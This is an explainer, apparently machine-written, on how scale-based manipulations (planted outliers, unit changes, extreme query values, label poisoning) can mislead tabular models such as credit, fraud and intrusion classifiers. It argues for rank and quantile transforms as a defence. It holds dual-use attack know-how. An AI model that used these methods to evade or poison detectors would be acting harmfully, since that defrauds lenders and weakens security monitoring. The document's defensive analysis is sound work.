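# Rank and quantile input transforms as a defence against scale-based manipulation of tabular models

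## How tabular models use scale, and how it can be manipulated

Rank and quantile transforms are preprocessing steps that keep the order of the values in a numeric column but discard their size. Engineers mostly use them to handle skewed columns and outliers, but discarding size might also protect models that an attacker can mislead by changing how large a number is. To judge that defence, readers need to know how the models work, how software puts columns on a common scale, and who can interfere.

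A tabular model predicts a label or a number from a row of named columns. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) uses a bank's loan applications as an example. Each row describes a customer, with marital status and employment type as categories, income as a number, and possibly a missing value for previous loans. A credit-scoring model might output "low-risk", "medium-risk" or "high-risk" from such a row. The columns share no unit. Income in euros may run from a few thousand to several hundred thousand, with a long right tail, while the number of previous loans is usually below ten. Many models add, subtract or multiply numbers from different columns, so the choice of unit is effectively part of their input.

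### Min–max scaling and standardisation

The usual remedy is to rescale every column before the model uses it. Min–max scaling takes the smallest and the largest value in a set of stored rows and computes

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

The column 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 becomes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1. Standardisation instead subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the mean. The same five values have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 14.1, so 20 becomes −1.41, 40 becomes 0 and 60 becomes 1.41.

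Software typically fits the scaler once, keeps two numbers per column and applies them to every later row. Values in later rows can fall outside the original range. In an example from the user guide of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, a min–max scaler fitted on a column running from 0 to 2 turns a new value of −3 into −1.5. Neither method caps its output unless someone adds a clipping step.

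Both methods are straight-line functions, so they preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between values. If someone multiplies a column by 1,000 in both the stored and new rows and refits the scaler, the scaled values don't change. A logarithm changes the relative sizes of the gaps, and neither method can restore them. Both methods are also vulnerable because a single extreme row can greatly shift the maximum, mean or standard deviation that the scaler stores.

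### Which models depend on scale

A linear model multiplies each column by a learned weight and adds up the results, so a value twice as large contributes twice as much. Scale also affects training. Most linear models used in practice are regularised, which means that training penalises large weights. A column of small numbers needs a large weight to have much influence, so the penalty falls on it harder. According to the scikit-learn guide, a column whose variance is orders of magnitude larger than the others' may also dominate the quantity that training minimises. Neural networks stack many such weighted sums with non-linear functions in between, so they depend on scale too. RV, Lemaitre and Unterthiner note in *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers* that gradient-based methods often assume roughly standardised columns, and that unscaled data can slow their training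 or prevent it from converging.

Nearest-neighbour methods label a new row using the stored rows closest to it, and the column with the widest range dominates the distance. scikit-learn's *Importance of Feature Scaling* demonstrates this with wine data in which proline varies between 0 and 1,000 and hue between 1 and 10. Without scaling, a modest difference in proline outweighs the whole range of hue. After standardisation, both columns lie roughly between −3 and 3, and the fitted model is completely different.

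The same page also reduces the wine table to its two directions of greatest variance and trains a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on those. Accuracy is 35.19% on unscaled data and 96.30% on standardised data. The test set holds only 54 wines, and the example is meant to illustrate the effect of scaling, so the size of the difference is not a reliable guide to other tables. scikit-learn also warns that scaling can hurt when the columns with small values are mostly noise, since it increases the noise's influence on the model.

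Decision trees are the exception because they compare one column at a time with a threshold, such as "income above 45". Applying a strictly increasing function to the whole column before training changes the threshold's value but not how it splits the training rows. scikit-learn describes tree-based models as "(almost) not affected by scaling".

Galili and Meilijson (2016), in *Splitting matters*, explain the "almost". Training rows only pin a threshold down to a gap between two values, and the software has to choose a point inside the gap. In their example the training values are 1, 2 and 10, and the tree has to separate 2 from 10. Many packages choose the midpoint, 6. If someone squares the column first, the midpoint between 4 and 100 is 52, which corresponds to 7.2 on the original scale. A new row with the value 7 therefore falls above the threshold in the first case and below it in the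 second. (The paper works its example with a new value of 8, which lies above both thresholds; 7 shows the shift.)

The effect is small once a split rests on a reasonable number of rows. In the simple one-threshold setting that Galili and Meilijson analyse, a poor choice of point within the gap causes about 9% misclassification when 10 rows determine the split and about 1% when 100 do. Choosing the midpoint roughly halves both figures. A tree is unaffected by a change of scale only if the same function is applied to the training rows and the new rows. A tree with the threshold "income above 45" has no protection against new rows that arrive in a different unit.

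### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are a newer family of pretrained models that compare rows in a learned way. At prediction time, they take labelled rows, called context rows, and use them to label new rows, called query rows, without further training. They compare rows using attention over rows. For each query row, the model computes a similarity score with every context row and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much each context row contributes to the result.

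*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines how three of these models make predictions. In TabPFNv2, a weighted vote over the context rows' labels, using the attention weights from one late layer, closely approximates the model's predictions. The result of the vote correlates at 0.89 with the model's own probabilities. Replacing those weights with equal ones reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, about what always guessing the most common class would give. Mitra follows a similar rule less exactly. TabICLv2 instead acts as if it averaged its internal representations of the context rows in each class and gave the query row the class with the nearest average.

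Votes weighted by similarity and nearest averages are both related to the nearest-neighbour method, but they use a learned measure of closeness instead of plain distance. This is a reason to expect predictions to depend somewhat on the gaps between values. How much they do has to be tested, since pretraining may have taught a model to tolerate some distortions. Built-in preprocessing may also affect this dependence. TabPFNv2, for instance, takes in a raw version of each table, a scaled version and one based on quantiles.

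Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, points out that some data platforms run tabular foundation models directly on the table where the data are stored, so the context rows can come straight from operational data. Anyone who can write to that table can change the next prediction without waiting for a training run, and can delete the offending row afterwards.

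### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means changing a row at prediction time to change its prediction. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso describe an attacker who starts with a row of one class and changes its values within the domain's limits (a transaction amount has to stay positive, for example). The attack succeeds if the classifier then assigns the class the attacker wants.

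Poisoning means changing the training, context or reference rows to change later predictions. Reference rows are the stored rows that software uses to compute a new value's rank or quantile. For an ordinary scaler, they are the rows used to calculate the minimum and maximum, or the mean and standard deviation.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers by what they can access. A test-time attacker controls only the query row. A context-time attacker cannot change the model's weights but, depending on the attack, can change labels, change values in some context rows, or only influence which genuine rows enter the context. These differences matter for scale because changing a value that feeds the scaler can affect many more rows than changing a value in one query row.

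A scale-based manipulation is an attack that exploits the magnitude of values or the gaps between them, rather than their order. Defenders mostly need to consider four kinds, some of which are at least as likely to happen by accident as on purpose.

### Manipulation 1: a two-sided distortion

An order-preserving distortion applies a strictly increasing function to a column, which changes the gaps between values but not their order. The distortion is two-sided if it applies the same function to the reference rows and the new rows.

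Suppose a nearest-neighbour model stores two rows, one with the value 10 and the label "repaid", the other with the value 100 and the label "defaulted". A new row has the value 40, which is closer to 10, so the model predicts "repaid". Taking base-10 logarithms changes the stored values to 1 and 2 and the new value to about 1.6, which is closer to 2, so the model predicts "defaulted". Min–max scaling to the range 0 to 1 does not prevent this, because the new row is at 0.33 without the logarithm and at 0.60 with it.

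Biloš and colleagues use three order-preserving functions: a signed cube root, a soft exponential, and a function that replaces each value with its rank in the column. They describe these as perturbations of the context set, and some of them lower the accuracy of some models. They designed the functions to test a theory of how the models work, so the experiments are not evidence that anyone has attacked a deployed system this way.

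To do this on purpose, a person would need to control something upstream of both sets of rows. Two hypothetical examples are an employee who maintains a lender's data pipeline and a supplier who sells a fraud team a ready-made column covering past and present transactions. The same thing can also happen by accident, for example if an analyst rebuilds the table, stores income as a logarithm this time, and leaves a nearest-neighbour model running on the result.

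### Manipulation 2: a one-sided distortion

Here the function applies to only the reference rows or only the new rows. The simplest case is a change of unit. Suppose a lender fits a min-max scaler on monthly incomes in thousands of euros, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10. An applicant who earns 3.2 thousand euros gets a scaled value of 0.24. If the feed for new applications then switches to euros, the same income is entered as 3,200 and its scaled value becomes 355.

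A linear model that rewards income will now approve almost anyone. A tree does little better, because every applicant exceeds every income threshold. The new applicants keep their order relative to one another, but each now ranks above every stored row. Unlike a two-sided distortion, this one destroys the order between new and stored rows, which matters for any defence that relies on comparing their values.

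This attack is also hypothetical. The attacker would have to control a data feed, such as a loan broker who submits applications in bulk, or an intruder who has altered the software that measures network traffic so that it reports durations in milliseconds where the detector expects microseconds. A careless software update is enough to cause the same error by accident, so a defender who sees a whole column shift by a factor of 1,000 overnight should probably suspect an update first.

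### Manipulation 3: one huge value in the rows used to fit the scaler

Min–max scaling maps 60 to 1 in the earlier column of 20, 30, 40, 50, 60. Adding one row with the value 60,000 and refitting leaves the minimum at 20 but increases the range from 40 to 59,980.

| Value | Scaled, original five rows | Scaled, after adding 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
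| 50 | 0.75 | 0.0005 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.0007 |
| 60,000 | – | 1 |

The genuine rows are now almost indistinguishable in this column. The column no longer has any real effect on a nearest-neighbour model, because the differences within it are too small compared with those in other columns. A linear model that keeps its old weights treats every customer as if they had the minimum value. Standardisation fails in the same way, shrinking the distance between 20 and 60 from 2.83 standard deviations to 0.0018. A tree retrained on the rescaled rows would change very little, because the rescaling is linear and applies to every row.

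Outliers can compress the other values in a column even when nobody has manipulated the data. RV and colleagues scale a table of Californian housing blocks in which most blocks have an average occupancy between 0 and 6 people per house and a few have more than 1,200. Min–max scaling puts the occupancy values of all the ordinary blocks between 0 and 0.005. Standardisation puts most of them between −0.2 and 0.2, whereas the standardised incomes for the same blocks range from −2 to 4.

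Published threat models do include the access needed to do this deliberately. Alparslan assumes an attacker who can write to the source of the context. Adding one exact copy of a target row with the wrong label flipped 53% of TabICL's previously correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's, on average over 30 datasets. That attack works through the label and does not manipulate scale. A planted value of 60,000 would not need a false label, since a scaler does not use labels, so a check for mislabelled rows would not catch it.

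The most concrete opportunity for manipulation is in intrusion detection. Nassiri and colleagues classify network traffic from two public datasets, using 2,000 labelled rows as context, and fit a standardising scaler on those rows. In a system built this way, anyone who can alter a context row's values can also change the mean and standard deviation used to scale every query row. The pipeline drops rows with infinite or missing values before it draws the context, but a very large finite number would get past that filter.

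The paper does not test this route. Its planted rows carry a trigger defined in standardised units. Random sampling would also give such a system some protection, at least against an attacker who can only add a row to the underlying table. One of the two datasets has about a million distinct rows, so a random draw of 2,000 would usually miss a single planted one. The planted scaler value is therefore a hypothetical attack on a documented design. It would have little effect on ranks, because one extra row moves any other value by at most one place.

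### Manipulation 4: an extreme value in the row to be predicted

The last kind of manipulation changes a new row and leaves the stored rows alone. If the min–max scaler is fitted on values from 20 to 60 as before, a new value of 6,000 is scaled to 149.5. In a linear fraud score that gives this column a weight of −0.5, the value lowers the score by about 75 points. Every other column contributes at most a point or so, so the rest of the row has almost no effect on the result. A tree treats 6,000 the same as 61, because both fall on the same side of every threshold learned from values up to 60.

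This is evasion. The attacker's position is well documented in fraud detection, where the fraudster chooses many of the values in a transaction's row. Kireev and colleagues give the toy example of a fraudster who changes a transaction from $200 to $2,000 and still escapes detection. They use it to argue that an attacker on tabular data is limited by the cost of a change, not by how noticeable it is.

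Melo, Bravo and colleagues, working largely at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, set more specific limits in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2023). They interviewed domain experts about what card fraudsters can change. In their model, an attacker can change the amount to anything from 2% to five times the original, shift the time by up to a week, switch to another stolen card, and fake a location. Under those limits, the $200 transaction could become $1,000 but not $2,000.

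Their work also shows how much of the row a fraudster cannot change directly. Fraud models rely heavily on computed columns, such as the number of transactions on a card in the last 24 hours, which a fraudster can change only by making real transactions. In one of their examples, a card has spent 1,200 in the past hour, including the current transaction of 100. Cutting that transaction to 50 lowers the total only to 1,150. A factor of five on the amount is much smaller than the factor of 100 or more in the toy calculation above, which suggests that truly extreme values in card data will more often be errors than attacks.

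In credit scoring, an applicant can enter any number as their income, and whether a false figure is caught depends on what the lender verifies. A modest exaggeration is more plausible than an absurd one. It works by moving the applicant above others in the income ranking, so it belongs with the attacks that stay within realistic limits and change a row's rank.

The evidence for intrusion detection comes from laboratory experiments. Nassiri and colleagues poisoned the context by setting selected columns to 10 standard deviations above the mean in 10 of the 2,000 context rows and labelling those rows benign. They then gave malicious query rows the same extreme values in those columns. On one dataset, TabPFN-2.5 classified 96% of these malicious rows as benign, and TabICL more than 99%. The attack depends on the false labels, so the result is weak evidence of what extreme values do alone.

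The paper's separate evasion experiment treats every retained column as changeable and does not enforce the rules of network protocols. Nassiri and colleagues therefore present the result as a weakness of the model and do not claim that an attacker could generate matching traffic. An intruder can send longer or larger packets, but it is harder to know whether the resulting row would contain the intended extreme value and the attack would still work.

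### Rank and quantile transforms

A rank transform replaces each value in a column with its position in sorted order, so 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60,000 become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A quantile transform replaces each value with the fraction of reference values at or below it. If the reference values are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, a new value of 45 becomes 0.6. Sometimes the transform then maps this fraction to a normal distribution.

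## What a rank or quantile transform guarantees

Both transforms rest on a count. For a column with n reference values, the empirical distribution function is

F(x) = (number of reference values at or below x) / n.

With the reference values 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, F(20) is 0.2 and F(60) is 1. F stays flat between neighbouring reference values and rises by 1/n at each one, so 41 and 49 both become 0.6. The University of Washington's *Testing*, a chapter of lecture notes on statistical tests, defines a value's rank as the number of values in the column at or below it, which is n times F. For the reference rows, the rank and quantile transforms therefore carry the same information, and the same guarantees apply to both.

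### Why order-preserving distortions cancel out

Suppose someone applies a strictly increasing function g to every reference value and to the new value x. The proof that F does not change takes two lines:

1. Because g is strictly increasing, a reference value r is at or below x exactly when g(r) is at or below g(x).
2. The number of reference values at or below the new value is therefore the same before and after the distortion, and so is that number divided by n.

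The proof holds however the column is distributed. The function g need not be smooth or known to the defender, and it can differ between columns.

In the earlier nearest-neighbour example, the stored rows had the values 10 ("repaid") and 100 ("defaulted"), and taking logarithms changed the prediction for a new value of 40. A quantile transform maps the stored values to 0.5 and 1 and the new value to 0.5, with or without the logarithm, so the model predicts "repaid" both times. The prediction is stable, but not necessarily right. A new value of 99 also maps to 0.5 and gets the label "repaid", although it is almost equal to the stored value labelled "defaulted".

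The proof fails if g merges values. A cap at 50 turns the reference values into 20, 30, 40, 50 and 50, which raises F(50) from 0.8 to 1. Heavy rounding has a similar effect. The proof also fails if g differs between rows. Converting only the Swiss customers' incomes from francs to euros can change the order of the column, even though it preserves the order among those customers. Finally, the proof assumes an exact count, so the guarantee holds only approximately for software that interpolates between stored values.

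### Only the order can survive every distortion

For a column of distinct values, no transform can resist every order-preserving distortion and still keep any information about the gaps between values.

The result comes from the theory of rank tests. The University of Washington notes, which draw on Lehmann's textbook *Testing Statistical Hypotheses*, state it in general form. A function of the data is invariant under a family of distortions if no distortion in the family changes its output. It is a maximal invariant if it also gives two datasets the same output only when some distortion in the family turns one into the other. Every invariant function is therefore a function of the maximal invariant. For continuous, strictly increasing distortions of a column without ties, the maximal invariant is the list of ranks.

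If a transform gives the same output after any strictly increasing function is applied to a column, that output can depend only on the column's ranks. For example, the columns 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 1, 2, 10, 11, 5,000, listed in the same row order, both have the ranks 1 to 5. Joining the points (20, 1), (30, 2), (40, 10), (50, 11) and (60, 5,000) with straight lines, and extending the first and last lines outwards, gives a strictly increasing function that turns the first column into the second. The transform must therefore give both columns the same output, even though the last gap is 10 in one and 4,989 in the other. The same construction works for any two columns with matching ranks.

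When new rows are included, F depends only on the order of the reference and new values combined in one column. It discards slightly more information than it has to, since it does not record that 41 is below 49.

More information survives when an attacker can apply fewer kinds of distortion. If the attacker can only add a constant to the whole column, the differences between values survive. If the attacker can also multiply the column by a positive number, the standardised values still survive. Lecture slides by Breheny make the same contrast for statistical tests. A t-test, which compares means, gives the same result when x becomes ax + b but a different one when x becomes log(x), whereas a rank-based test gives the same result in both cases. A defender worried only about a change of unit in both the stored and the new rows can therefore refit an ordinary scaler and keep the gaps between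 values. Ranks discard those gaps, so they are worth using only if other distortions are plausible or the defender also needs the protection against extreme values described next.

### How far planted rows can move other values

Invariance concerns distortions of a whole column. An attacker who controls only a few reference rows faces a different limit.

Suppose the attacker replaces k of the n reference rows. For any fixed x, each row adds 0 or 1 to the count of values at or below x, so replacing k rows changes the count by at most k and F(x) by at most k/n. Replacing 20 with 60,000 in the five-value column reaches this limit at x = 60, where F falls from 1 to 4/5.

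If the attacker adds k rows instead, let P(x) be the fraction of the planted values at or below x. The new column has n + k values, of which nF(x) + kP(x) are at or below x. Dividing by n + k and subtracting the old F(x) gives

change in F(x) = k/(n + k) × (P(x) − F(x)).

Both P(x) and F(x) lie between 0 and 1, so the change is at most k/(n + k) in either direction. By the same argument in reverse, deleting k of n rows changes F by at most k/n.

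Adding 60,000 to the five-value column has the following effect:

| Value | F, original five rows | F, after adding 60,000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.167 | −0.033 |
| 30 | 0.400 | 0.333 | −0.067 |
| 40 | 0.600 | 0.500 | −0.100 |
| 50 | 0.800 | 0.667 | −0.133 |
| 60 | 1.000 | 0.833 | −0.167 |

F(60) falls from 1 to 5/6, a change of exactly k/(n + k) = 1/6. The other values move less, because a planted value above x lowers F(x) in proportion to F(x)'s current size. The size of the planted value doesn't affect these rows, so 61 would have had the same effect as 60,000.

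The mean, standard deviation and min–max range have no such limit. The same planted row moves the mean from 40 to about 10,033, the standard deviation from 14.1 to about 22,346 and the range from 40 to 59,980. A planted value ten times as large would multiply these new figures by roughly ten.

In a more realistic example, the intrusion-detection setup from the previous section, the attacker poisons 10 of 2,000 context rows. If the context rows are also the reference rows, the attacker can move F by at most 0.005 at any point, which is small even compared with ordinary sampling variation. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, an F computed from 2,000 random rows has at least a 95% chance of lying within about 0.03 of the population's distribution function everywhere. An attacker would have to replace more than 60 of the 2,000 rows to exceed that margin.

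Moving the middle of the column a long way takes even more rows. To push the original median from 0.5 down to 0.4, the attacker must add 500 very large values to the existing 2,000 rows. How difficult that is depends on who can write to the table. A fixed number of planted rows has less effect as the reference set grows, but an attacker who can automate the writing may not care whether it takes 10 rows or 500.

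The bounds cover only the effect of planted rows on the transformed values of other rows. The planted rows themselves can have any transformed value, and if the model also trains on them or uses them as context, they can influence it directly.

Second, the bounds apply to the model's input, and a small change in the input can still change a prediction. For a linear model with fixed weights, replacing k of the n reference rows changes any row's score by at most k/n times the sum of the absolute weights. With 20 columns, absolute weights no larger than 2 and 10 replaced rows out of 2,000, that is at most 0.2. A tree has no comparable limit on its output. If it has a threshold at 0.600, a shift from 0.602 to 0.598 sends the row down the other branch, where the prediction may be very different. With the same 10 replaced rows, this can only happen to rows that were already within 0.005 of a threshold.

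### What happens to the four manipulations

The transform removes a two-sided distortion completely, provided that F uses reference values that have undergone the same distortion. Suppose an analyst rebuilds a table with income stored as a base-10 logarithm, but the pipeline keeps a quantile transform fitted on the old incomes of 20 to 60. The new incomes run from about 1.3 to 1.8, below every stored reference value, so F is 0 for all of them. The column is now constant in both the context rows and the query rows, and the model can learn nothing from it. Refitting the transform on the rebuilt table would have cancelled the distortion, because the reference values would then have been logarithms too.

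A planted outlier has a bounded effect on F. When someone added 60,000, min–max scaling squeezed the five genuine values into a range of 0.0007. With F, the distance between 20 and 60 shrinks only from 0.8 to 0.667. In a column of 2,000 reference values, one added row would shrink such distances by about 0.05%. This is consistent with RV and colleagues' observation that adding or removing outliers leaves a quantile transform approximately the same.

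They make the same observation about a robust scaler, which subtracts a central value and divides by a range, both based on percentiles. A robust scaler is a straight-line function, so it leaves extreme values extreme. If the median is 40 and the middle half of the values runs from 30 to 50, it turns a new value of 6,000 into 298. A defender worried only about outliers in the reference rows could use it to keep the relative gaps between values, but it offers little protection against extreme values in the rows to be predicted.

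The quantile transform caps those values by mapping anything below the smallest reference value to 0 and anything above the largest to 1. scikit-learn's reference page, *QuantileTransformer*, describes the same behaviour in the library's implementation, which maps new values outside the fitted range to the bounds of the output distribution. In the earlier linear fraud score, a new value of 6,000 lowered the score by about 75 points. With the same weight of −0.5, the transformed column can lower the score by at most half a point, so the other columns can still affect the result.

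The cap limits how much influence one value can have, but an attacker can still use the full range. A fraudster who can write any number can raise a row's transformed value from 0.2 to 1 by changing 20 to 60, and an entry of 60 will look much less suspicious than 6,000. The transform also hides information the defender may want. RV and colleagues note that it makes outliers indistinguishable from other values and can produce "saturation artifacts" at the extremes. A fraud team would therefore benefit from checking raw values for implausible entries before transforming them.

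The transform caps the effect of a one-sided distortion but does not remove it. In the earlier example of a feed that switched from thousands of euros to euros, min–max scaling turned an income of 3,200 into 355. F turns it into 1, because the largest reference value is 10. The same happens to everyone who earns at least ten euros a month, so nearly all applicants get the same value as the lender's highest earner. A linear model can no longer give them absurdly high scores, but it still adds as much to each score as it would for the highest reference income, and it cannot distinguish the applicants by income. If the error affects only the reference rows, F turns nearly all new applicants' incomes into 0 instead.

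For a distortion that increases values, the damage to a single row is

F(g(x)) − F(x) = the fraction of reference values above x and at or below g(x).

A one-sided distortion therefore matters only as far as it moves new values past reference values. Inflating new values by 10% turns 45 into 49.5, which leaves F at 0.6, but it turns 46 into 50.6, which raises F to 0.8. With thousands of reference values, the steps in F are much smaller, and nearly every inflated value will pass at least a few reference values.

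Inflating incomes by a factor of 1,000 is at least easy to detect. If new rows come from the same distribution as n reference rows, the chance that a new value exceeds all of them is at most 1/(n + 1), or about 1 in 2,000 when n is 2,000. A batch in which most transformed incomes are exactly 1 therefore almost certainly results from an error or an attack. Inflating incomes by 10% leaves no such obvious sign, because the transformed values all remain plausible.

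### How normal output weakens the bounds

So far the output has been F, which lies between 0 and 1. Many pipelines add another step to give the column a bell-shaped distribution. The scikit-learn user guide (*preprocessing.rst*) gives the general formula as G⁻¹(F(x)), where G is the desired output distribution. For a standard normal distribution, G⁻¹ turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.99 into 2.33.

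Applying the inverse normal function to F does not affect the invariance proof, because a distortion that leaves F unchanged also leaves any function of F unchanged. It does change the poisoning bounds, because the function is steep near 0 and 1. Its slope at F is 1 divided by the height of the normal curve at the corresponding output. The slope is about 2.5 at the median, 5.7 at F = 0.9, 37.5 at F = 0.99 and almost 300 at F = 0.999.

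The inverse normal CDF is infinite at F = 1, so software has to clip it. scikit-learn clips the normal output at the column's minimum and maximum. An older version of its source code sets the threshold at 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to outputs of about −5.2 and 5.2.

With these limits, an attacker who replaces 10 of 2,000 reference rows and lowers F by the full 0.005 has the following effect:

| F before | F after | Normal output before | Normal output after | Size of change |
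|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.900 | 0.895 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.990 | 0.985 | 2.33 | 2.17 | 0.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.994 | 3.09 | 2.51 | 0.58 |
| 1.000 | 0.995 | 5.20 | 2.58 | 2.62 |

The same shift in F moves the largest value about 200 times as far as the median. In the five-value column, adding 60,000 moves the normal output for 60 from 5.2 to 0.97. Clipping still limits how far an output can move, unlike with the mean or the maximum, but the limit is now the full width of the output range, 10.4, however few rows the attacker controls.

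Normal output also gives an attacker more to gain from an extreme new value. With 2,000 distinct reference values, the second largest has F = 0.9995 and maps to 3.29, while the largest and anything above it map to 5.2. Moving from the second largest value to the largest therefore adds 1.9 to the model's input, about as much as moving from the median to the 97th percentile. With plain F, it would add 0.0005. A one-sided change of unit also becomes more harmful, because it puts nearly every new row at 5.2, well beyond almost all of the training rows.

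Nassiri and colleagues planted extreme values in 10 of 2,000 context rows. If no genuine value in a column were that large, F would map the planted values to 1 and the largest genuine value to 0.995, leaving a gap of only 0.005. Normal output would map them to 5.2 and 2.58, restoring much of the separation. These figures are calculated rather than taken from an experiment, and the planted rows would keep their false labels in either case.

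A defender who wants normal output can recover a useful bound by clipping F before the normal step. Clipping F to between 0.01 and 0.99 keeps the output between −2.33 and 2.33 and the slope at or below 37.5. Replacing k of n rows then moves any output by at most 37.5 × k/n, or 0.19 in the 2,000-row example, but the model can no longer distinguish values within the top 1% or within the bottom 1% of the column. Using F alone is simpler and keeps the original bound, so adding the normal step needs a reason, such as a measured gain in accuracy.

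### Labels and relations between columns remain exposed

The invariance proof and the poisoning bounds both cover one column at a time. Scikit-learn also applies the transform to each column independently.

The transform does not prevent attacks that change which values appear together in a row. Suppose a lender's reference rows include one customer with an income of 20 who repaid a loan of 5, and another with an income of 60 who repaid a loan of 50. An attacker swaps the two incomes. The income column contains the same numbers as before, so F does not change for any new applicant. A check on the column's minimum, mean or percentiles would not detect the swap either. But if the model learns from these rows, its data now include a customer with an income of 20 who repaid a loan of 50, which is misleading evidence about who can afford large loans.

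The transform also distorts correlations and distances within and across columns, according to the scikit-learn guide. If a table lists monthly income and debt payments in euros, subtracting the payments from the income shows what a customer has left. After the transform, a customer might have 0.4 for income and 0.7 for debt payments, and those values don't show whether the payments exceed the income.

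The formula for F does not include labels. Alparslan's attack adds one mislabelled copy of the target row, which changes F by at most 1/(n + 1) in every column, yet the attack flipped more than half of the predictions it targeted.

Biloš and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mitra, a model that already applies a quantile transform to its input. They credit this transform for Mitra's resistance to the distortion that replaces values with ranks. On the same 24 classification datasets, Mitra's accuracy was 88.1% without an attack, but it fell under two attacks that the per-column guarantee does not cover.

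One of these attacks, hub poisoning, flips the labels of the context rows that are closest on average to the other rows. It lowered Mitra's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.0. The other, SVD burial, uses singular value decomposition, a method that finds the weighted combinations of columns along which a table varies most and least. SVD burial lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, with an interval of 4.0 to 14.7.

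The paper's main text describes SVD burial as a joint reweighting of high-variance and low-variance directions, while its appendix describes it as adding a signal to only the query rows, along the direction in which the context rows vary least. Under both descriptions, the change to one column depends on the values in others, so SVD burial does not apply an increasing function to each column separately.

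These losses are not specific to Mitra. An ordinary neural network that Biloš and colleagues trained on the same poisoned rows lost 2.8 pp to hub poisoning and 10.2 pp to SVD burial. They did not run Mitra without its quantile step, so the experiment cannot show how much that step helped or hurt against either attack. It does show that a model with a quantile transform at its input can still lose several points of accuracy when someone tampers with labels or with combinations of columns.

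## Fitting the transform and protecting its reference rows

The bounds above assume that the transform counts reference rows exactly and that an attacker cannot change most of those rows. Software often approximates this count, and a careless installation may let outsiders write to the reference rows. The steps below are in the order an engineer would take them, with scikit-learn's QuantileTransformer as the main example. The worked figures for its behaviour are derived from its source code, not from a published test.

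### Choose reference rows from trusted training data

The reference rows should come from the training data only. Transforming the whole table before splitting it into training and test rows is a common mistake, according to a warning in Debian's *_data.py*, a packaged copy of scikit-learn's preprocessing code. This mistake leaks information from the test rows into training and biases the evaluation.

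Fitting the transform on the test rows as well as the training rows can hide the damage when the defence is tested. Suppose there are 8,000 training rows and 2,000 test rows, and the tester multiplies the test incomes by 1,000. A transform fitted on all 10,000 rows spreads the test incomes between 0.8 and 1 in their correct order, so the model can still distinguish the applicants. A transform fitted only on the training rows, as in deployment, would turn nearly all the test incomes into 1. Refitting on the training rows and repeating the test exposes the error.

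The defender also has to know who can write to the source of those rows. Alparslan sets out three requirements for the context of a tabular foundation model: control access to its source, make each prediction traceable, and validate the data at prediction time. These apply equally to reference rows, and access is easier to control because reference rows do not have to be live. The defender can copy them once into a read-only snapshot. Someone who later writes to the live table then cannot change the transform, although any context rows the model reads from that table remain exposed.

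Whoever fits the transform must also decide whether to remove duplicate rows. In one of the two intrusion-detection datasets they used, Nassiri and colleagues removed about 41% of the 1.77 million rows before sampling because they were exact copies of others. Removing copies stops an attacker from filling the reference by replaying one connection thousands of times, but not one who changes a digit in each copy. In a table with few columns, it may also delete many genuine rows that happen to match.

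Nassiri and colleagues also balance their 2,000 context rows between benign and malicious traffic. This balanced reference works if the model learns from rows on the same scale. But on a network where attacks are rare, the transformed values of live traffic will not be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a monitor that checks for an even spread would raise false alarms from the first day.

### What scikit-learn stores and computes

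By default, scikit-learn computes and stores 1,000 quantiles per column, using at most 10,000 rows. The quantiles are evenly spaced percentiles, from the smallest value to the largest. If the table has fewer than 1,000 rows, the code lowers the number of quantiles to the number of rows and prints a warning.

To transform a new value, the code interpolates linearly between the two stored quantiles on either side of it. With the reference values 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the stored quantiles correspond to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A new value of 45 becomes 0.625, whereas the exact count F gives 0.6. The smallest reference value becomes 0, whereas F gives 0.2. These differences are large only because the column has five values.

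The 10,000-row limit affects larger tables. If a column has a million distinct values, on average about 99 of them are larger than the largest value in a random sample of 10,000. The transform maps all of those genuine training values to 1. Unless the engineer sets the `random_state` parameter, each refit also draws a different sample, so the outputs change slightly even when the data do not. Setting `subsample=None` removes both effects, and sorting a column of a million numbers takes little time.

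A fixed `random_state` makes the selected row positions predictable to anyone who knows the seed and the number of rows. An attacker who could also choose the position of their rows in a million-row table might fill all 10,000 selected positions while supplying only 1% of the table. Few attackers have that much control, but `subsample=None` prevents this attack.

The code for scikit-learn's QuantileTransformer seems to be stable. The list of changed models in the June release notes, *Version 1.9* (2026), includes PowerTransformer but not QuantileTransformer, and the July 2026 development copy of scikit-learn's *sklearn/preprocessing/_data.py* applies the transform in the same way as the Debian copy. Transformers with the same name in other libraries may behave differently. The QuantileTransformer in Dask, a library for large datasets, uses approximate quantiles. An auditor should therefore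 check which package the pipeline imports.

### Set the rule for ties

If a column contains fifty 0s and fifty 1s and the software breaks ties by row number, the 0s get ranks 1 to 50 and the 1s get ranks 51 to 100. Two 0s can then be 49 ranks apart, while the last 0 and the first 1 are 1 rank apart. A nearest-neighbour model would treat that 0 and that 1 as almost the same and the two 0s as very different.

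Row order may also carry information that the model should not have. If someone sorted the table by label, with all the defaulted loans at the bottom, the ranks within the zeros partly reveal the label. Training accuracy would look excellent and later accuracy would not. (Tie-breaking also matters for interpreting the rank distortion that Biloš and colleagues tested, which the next section covers.)

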